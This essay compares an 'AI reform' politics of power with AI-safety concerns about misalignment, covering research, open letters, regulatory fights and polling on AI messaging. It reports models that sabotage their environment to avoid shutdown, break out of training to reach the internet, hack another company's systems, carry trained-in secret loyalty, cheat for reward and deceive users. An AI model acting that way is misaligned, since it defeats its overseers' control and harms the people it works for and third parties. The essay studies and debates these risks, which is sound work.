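Lovely replies that the institute tested the models, but competing companies made them. He blames the training. Companies reward a model for reaching a specific goal, such as fixing a software bug, which makes it better at getting things done but also teaches it to cheat. Models have recently become so capable that cheating can mean breaking into someone else's computers. He cites an estimate by the safety researcher Tim Hua that a predecessor of Mythos 5 broke out of its training environment about 10,000 times, and that the training probably rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic's safety report gave only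 rates. The model tried to reach the internet in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded about once in five tries. That is one success in every 10,000 episodes, so Hua's figure implies roughly 100 million episodes, a total he had to extrapolate. The true number of escapes could be much lower, but the training could still have taught the model a bad lesson.

In OpenAI's case the evidence of competition is more direct, though second-hand. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had relaxed its usual precautions to catch up with Anthropic at hacking. Newport writes in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that companies usually restrict such tests carefully because they know that the models' plans are unpredictable.

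It is harder to say whether competition caused the problem or only aggravated it. Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, which found an OpenAI model sabotaging its virtual environment to avoid being shut down. In a book passage that Lovely reprinted with his AISI report, Ladish guesses that OpenAI seldom trained the model to accept a shutdown in the middle of a task because "they didn't care about that". A company under less pressure, or under a stricter regulator, could correct that neglect. But Ladish adds that developers don't control which goals training produces and "can't reliably steer" them. A public laboratory using the same methods would lack the same knowledge, though it might give itself more time to acquire it.

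Competition therefore seems to make the danger considerably worse, but it does not seem to be the only source. A proper test would need a model that a public body trained itself, without competing against anyone, and no public body is known to have built one this capable.

### Safety research on who holds power

When he announced the book to effective altruists, Lovely wrote that AI reform breaks with AI safety's "narrow focus on technical solutions". But some of the most prominent safety research of 2025 is about power.

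Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Like Lovely's example of robot soldiers, their argument starts from the fact that a dictator depends on people, who can refuse orders, and they apply this to officials as well. A president might order the army's AI systems to obey the president rather than the law. The head of an AI company might train models to be secretly loyal to that person, and the models could pass on this loyalty as they helped build their successors. The government and the army might then buy those models without knowing about the loyalty. A company whose AI sped up its own research might also pull far ahead of everyone else and let only a handful of insiders use its best tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

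Such plots depend on technical alignment succeeding, since the plotter needs a secretly loyal model to actually be loyal. Some remedies are technical, such as inspecting models for hidden loyalties. Others are institutional, including rules against building systems that serve one person and arrangements for several bodies to share access to the strongest models and monitor one another.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power even if no person or AI plotted to take it and every AI system followed its instructions. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles more cheaply, the pressure to serve people fades. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI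 companies would resemble one that lives off oil, and could neglect its citizens' schools and ignore their protests. A firm that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. These changes would reinforce each other, because people without earnings would have less political influence, and a government that didn't need them would do less to protect what they had left.

Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that owners who told their obedient machines to look after everybody would lose out to competitors. This is very close to the economic layer of Lovely's Alignment Polycrisis. The main difference is that he blames particular companies for starting the process, while they describe a drift that could continue under new owners. If they are right, taking AI away from the people who now control it would not be enough.

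The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, goes further. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future would be if it did. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent, and a surviving world would achieve only 10 percent of its potential value. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best possible. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 percent. Leaving those threats in place but making the surviving world as good as possible would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

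The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on the 10 percent figure. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that a single moral mistake could waste most of what the future might offer. People might create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer, and treat them badly. Readers who think a free and comfortable world would already have most of the value of the best one will put the figure much higher, and the gap will shrink. MacAskill also thinks concentrated power would make a very good future less likely, since fewer moral views would have any weight in the bargaining. Like Lovely, he believes solving alignment would leave a great deal unsettled, but he is thinking mostly about how good the long-term future will be, while Lovely is thinking about wages and permission.

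### How narrow is AI safety?

Lovely's charge is out of date as an account of what safety researchers study. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares either. They are so pessimistic about solving alignment soon that they propose a political remedy, a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Even MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, has appeared on an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about who should steer a superintelligence if somebody did solve alignment.

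The charge is more convincing as a complaint about habits. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, makes a similar complaint. It describes a "technical, existential-risk-focused community" that sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition.

Lovely could fairly say that much of the field treats the decision to build advanced AI as already made, and this narrower charge would be harder to answer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly assume that somebody will build it, and ask how to keep any one group from abusing it. They want several institutions to share access, but they don't make the public's agreement a condition of building it. MacAskill, too, is mainly concerned with what happens after advanced AI arrives. The charge doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the same halt as Lovely.

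### Replies to Lovely himself

None of these works responds to Lovely. Safety writers and their readers are mostly friendly when they address him directly, and sustained criticism is rare.

Readers responded warmly to Lovely's forum post about the Jacobin essay. One called it by far the strongest case tailored to leftists that they had seen for taking the problem seriously, and hoped that its many references to effective altruism wouldn't put leftists off. The longest comments discussed how far an Italian Futurist whom Andreessen had praised had really been a fascist. No commenter addressed the claim that capitalism was the deeper problem. When Lovely announced the book, he asked for public criticism so that he could improve the ideas, and the reply he got wished him luck.

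Marina Bolotnikova interviewed Lovely for Vox on 15 September 2026, under a headline about people who fear AI "wasting time fighting each other". He quotes her on the book's website as saying that he "transcends the warring tribes". On the same page, Luke Kemp, who has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls the book the best he has read on AI. Authors choose their own endorsements, so these show that he has admirers in and around the field but not what doubters think. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had him on its podcast in October for *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)*, which suggests interest but not necessarily agreement. MINT Research cites his newsletter for the facts of the Hugging Face break-in but does not discuss his politics.

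No safety researcher seems to have reviewed the book at length and argued with it. The sharpest direct objection comes from a reader who commented on Lovely's AISI report. The reader pointed out that two of the three recent disclosures involved the same outside evaluator, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. The reader called this "a lab-safety story more than an alignment one" and asked who audits the auditors. The objection is stronger against the accidental cases than against AISI's, where the internet access was deliberate and safety-trained models still went beyond the test. Lovely would probably welcome the question about auditors, because it is about who can hold these organisations to account.

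## Whether the two framings help or hinder each other in public campaigns

### One letter, two responses

Lovely and the safety writers rarely argue with each other directly, but in the summer of 2026 they responded to the same document. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier letter. They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. Pacing means slowing or briefly halting frontier development by agreement or law. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to do this.

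Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and thinks it could well kill everyone, endorsed the whole letter. By the time Mowshowitz (2026) published *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He thought the letter went about as far as it could without losing such people, and particularly liked the word "pace" because it avoided the older arguments over a "pause" or a "shutdown".

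In *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, Lovely called the letter welcome but inadequate. He and Mowshowitz drew opposite conclusions from how unobjectionable its proposal was. Mowshowitz valued a request that almost nobody could reasonably refuse. Lovely had once recommended a pause button for the same reason, but had come to think that being unobjectionable was most of its appeal.

Mowshowitz and Lovely also want different things from a slowdown. Before the Hugging Face break-in, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force the whole industry to slow down, but he wanted the law to require any company that failed safety tests to pause its training. After the break-in, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and repair its models. A company that passed the tests could continue, but that would not satisfy Lovely, who objects to replacing human labour without the public's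 agreement. He also blames the industry for convincing much of Washington that nobody can stop the project, and a letter from the industry's own staff about how fast to proceed does little to change that belief.

But people's views of the letter don't split neatly along the two framings. Soares, whose worry is misalignment, also found it too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by promising better commutes. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording, but expected that "stop" would lose the letter a lot of signatures. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who did sign, gave a reason that Lovely could have given, that democratic processes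 rather than individual labs should set the pace of AI.

One of Mowshowitz's readers raised the more practical doubt that open letters from employees tend to work when they pressure management, whereas this one tried to influence the US government. Several of the managers had also signed it. From Lovely's point of view that is a serious weakness, because staff with scarce skills could have made demands of their own employers.

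### Where the policies conflict

The signatories did not specify the rules. The table shows which way each framing tends to push people on five possible policies, though people who share a framing often disagree. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model.

| Policy | Misalignment framing | Power framing |
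|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Favours it if nobody knows how to control the machines. Work could resume once somebody does. | Favours it until the public agrees to the project, but has to ask who enforces the halt. |
| Pacing laws | Favours them, because they buy time for safety research. | Accepts them as a start. They leave the same companies in charge and the same goal in place. |
| Outside testing | Favours it as a way to catch dangerous behaviour before release. | Favours it if the testers are independent. A test of obedience doesn't reveal who benefits. |
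| Open model weights | Mostly opposes them for the strongest models, because nobody can recall a published model. | Often favours them, because they loosen a few owners' grip on the technology. |
| A single government-run project | Divided. It would end the race between companies, but one failure could be enough. | Mostly opposes it, because it puts the most powerful technology under one authority. |

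The two framings conflict most over open weights. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. A hospital in a poor country can run it without paying an American company, and rival firms can build on it and push prices down. Six months later, researchers discover that the model deceives its users when it is under pressure. Had the developer kept the weights private, it could withdraw the model, but thousands of copies are now on other people's machines, and some of their owners have trained away the safeguards. Publishing the weights spread power but removed the means of controlling the model. It also wouldn't spread power evenly, since the owners of the largest data centres could run the most copies.

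Commercial interests complicate the argument. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Anthropic sells access to models it keeps private, while Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who wants to run a model. Each man's position suits his business, but that does not make either of them wrong.

A halt could itself concentrate power. Somebody would have to find the large data centres, inspect them and punish cheats, and would then know more than anyone else about where the world's computing power was. If a government enforced the halt and let its own army carry on in secret, it could end up with the only advanced AI in existence. Mowshowitz quotes the AI commentator Daniel Faggella, who sees "international tyranny and lock-in" at one extreme and uncontrollable AGI released in all directions at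 the other. Rival states could reduce the danger of a single enforcer by inspecting one another, as the superpowers did under the missile treaty of 1987. Lovely wants a halt and distrusts concentrated power, so he needs an answer to this problem at least as much as Soares does.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei proposed a detailed plan in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing from the leading labs, put evaluators inside them and let the government block dangerous training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. According to Parekh, Anthropic already waits 14 days. Amodei opposes a general pause.

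Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar and still one of his advisers, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage, often by making compliance too expensive for newcomers.

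Sacks has a point about the cost, since a company of Anthropic's size can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators far more easily than a new competitor can. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would bind whichever company had the strongest model, often Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up.

In September, Sacks wanted the labs to slow down voluntarily and ask for nothing in return, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He was also telling interviewers that public fear was "becoming a panic", as CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But the signatories of the July letter had said that competition prevented companies from slowing down alone. Anthropic imposes 14 days on itself but wants 60 or more from Congress, which fits their account, although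 Sacks could reply that nothing forces Anthropic to stop at 14. Instead of an approval regime, he would rely on product liability, the law that lets injured customers sue a manufacturer, but lawsuits would come too late after an AI takeover.

People on the left share the suspicion but draw a different conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a much better response to the risk of regulatory capture, because if the companies are writing the rules to suit themselves, Congress can ask somebody else to write them.

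Sacks's charge shows how the power framing can damage the case for controlling AI, since anyone can accuse a safety campaigner of serving the big companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking people who warn about AI. Some accused them of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic, and others of belonging to a "doomer cult" or the "woke left". Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future. Johnston looked for accounts that were already pushing these attacks, so his data can identify the most active ones but not how many people distrusted the campaigners for reasons of their own. He also found critics with no known industry ties, a few of them on the left.

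### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts regulators, academics and funders from harms that AI is causing now. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) attribute this view to many AI ethics researchers. The complaint returned in September 2026, when extinction was in the news again. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that people who blindly believe the extinction warnings will miss the danger of economic and social upheaval. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) made a similar case from the left.

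Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

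Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

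One result did suggest that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered dozens of hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of statistical significance (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

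The post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that people who read the extinction argument don't stop caring about biased software. They did not study whether a foundation that funds extinction research gives less to anything else, or whether a parliamentary committee with limited time spends it on the wrong subject. Money and committee time are limited in a way that worry apparently isn't, and much of the ethics researchers' complaint was about money and regulators.

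### Which message moves people

Campaigners also need to know which worry will get someone to sign a petition. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything very important.

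Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about extinction came last overall but ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The ranking seems to favor Lovely, whose subtitle promises a book about a race "to replace us". But in the same researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs and rarely connected them with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Lovely has to persuade such people that companies are responsible when they lose their work to a machine, which is harder than getting them to worry about losing it.

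The test only ranks messages against one another, so the last-place message might still persuade many people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than ringing a member of Congress. The organisations behind the research themselves campaign on AI risk, but they were looking for a strategy, so they had as much reason to want an accurate answer as a convenient one.

None of the six themes was concentrated power, the framing Lovely uses. The closest was inequality, which did poorly except among people aged 25 to 34, but a message about unequal incomes is quite different from one about a few executives deciding everyone's future. In the Seismic Foundation's earlier survey of five countries, 42 percent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did, so campaigns have some distrust to appeal to. No published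 test from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare appeals to power, jobs and extinction.

Events since the survey have made its conclusion about extinction look less secure. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote, reasonably at the time, that three years of warnings about extinction had not mobilised the public. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Johnston counted 173 million views of the announcement within about two weeks, and cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests AI gained more importance among the public in a week than in the previous year.

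Coxon's message combined the two framings, since it was about both a deadly technology and the conduct of the people building it. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, argues that in 2023 people could dismiss AI executives who talked about doom as eccentrics, but that by 2026 the companies were far richer, people knew more about how they behaved, and stories about rogue models were appearing constantly. If he is right, distrust of the companies helped the extinction warning spread. One resignation is too little evidence to establish that, and Coxon's standing as an insider may have mattered as much as anything in the message.

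### Allies with different reasons

In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) writes that AI will not exterminate the human race and that readers should worry about the people and corporations who profit from it. He has often accused the industry of "doom marketing", or advertising the power of its products by calling them dangerous. Yet he thinks the idea that AI could cause human extinction may help strengthen the movement against big technology companies.

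He is open about his disbelief, so nobody could accuse him of frightening people with a story he thinks is false. But a movement that relied on that fear would be in trouble if its members came to agree with him. His account of responsibility also has a weakness. He writes that AI systems have hacked companies because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". OpenAI's staff trained the models that broke into Hugging Face and set them a test, but nobody directed them to attack another company. That difference is the misalignment problem, and a campaign would have little reason to ask for research on control if it denied that the difference exists.

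Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* offers an easier way to combine the arguments, because readers don't have to settle whether AI will drive people extinct. Either way, it asks why anyone should give ruthless private companies such power over the future. The left was slow to reach this point. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) complained in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had chosen to hate, mock and ignore the technology all at once.

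Lovely also hopes for allies on the right. His book's website quotes Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist and editor at large of the magazine Compact, who calls it "easily the most important book in the world right now". The site also quotes praise from Jacobin and from Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Conti has written essays called "The End of Vocation" and "Big Tech's War on Human Achievement", whose titles suggest he cares at least as much about the meaning of work as about wages. A socialist and a conservative can both want to stop a machine that replaces people, but they might disagree about what should happen afterwards. If the machine were built anyway, a generous public income would solve much of the socialist's problem but do little for a conservative who worries about losing meaningful work.

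Andrew Day, a senior editor of The American Conservative, came to the subject differently, through the misalignment framing, though he might have had little patience with an attack on capitalism. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) reluctantly agrees with Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist he usually attacks. He thinks any threat to digital systems deserves to be taken seriously because AI agents are not acting reliably and so much of the physical world now depends on software. Day also reports a developing consensus on the right that "AI doomerism" is foolish or worse, and says that his own executive director disagrees with him. Conti and Day are therefore evidence that a cross-party coalition is possible, but not that either of them speaks for many conservatives.

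In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described the existing opposition to AI as a coalition of trade unions that fear for their members' jobs, environmentalists who object to data centres, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, and defenders of states' rights who don't want Washington to override state laws. AI safety people disagree about whether these concerns distract from the largest risks. Sun thinks some of the opposition's energy could be wasted, but that a broad popular movement could exist alongside precise policymaking.

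Some effective altruists have a more personal difficulty with such allies. Someone may fear that AI will help terrorists create a pandemic, and so welcome anything that slows it down, while believing that campaigners greatly exaggerate data centres' water use. Political movements have always needed people who share a goal for different reasons. But the same habit of opposing whatever is new has also blocked housing and nuclear power, and a person who regrets that will dislike encouraging it. Weak reasons also produce badly aimed laws. If a town bans a data centre to save water, the company can build it elsewhere and train the same model. It seems best to cooperate on particular laws and keep correcting bad arguments.

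Anger is a further risk for a campaign that names culprits. Sun mentions a petrol bomb thrown at Sam Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. She compares this with the automation of American factories in the twentieth century, when unions could bargain over the new machines and win higher wages in return. Most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them. Organising workers, which interests Lovely, would give some of that anger a peaceful outlet that a purely technical safety programme does not offer.

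### AI reform and the "missing quadrant"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also want to move beyond the old camps, but without joining Lovely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI chief executives believe in the power but overlook the obstacles, while defenders of existing professions and institutions do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. For example, a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials however quickly AI discovers it, so they would like someone to work out how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

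Kapoor and colleagues have much in common with AI reform. Both positions treat AI as powerful, want public institutions to shape it and regard alignment as only one part of the answer. But Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics share the executives' belief that technology alone drives events, and so focus on slowing it. Lovely's campaign for a stop fits that description fairly well. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and put their effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents, while Lovely wants to prevent the most capable machine from being built.

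The disagreement is largely about how long the obstacles will last. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to set the pace. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Lovely can answer that competition reduces the obstacles over time, since a firm that reorganises itself around AI will undercut one that waits. Both could be right. A law firm might take ten years to change its habits, while a new company with almost no lawyers could take its clients in three.

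If the obstacles persist, governments will have time to retrain people and change the tax system, and the case for an emergency stop will be weaker. Lovely's point about consent would still apply, although a slow transition would at least give voters several elections to object.
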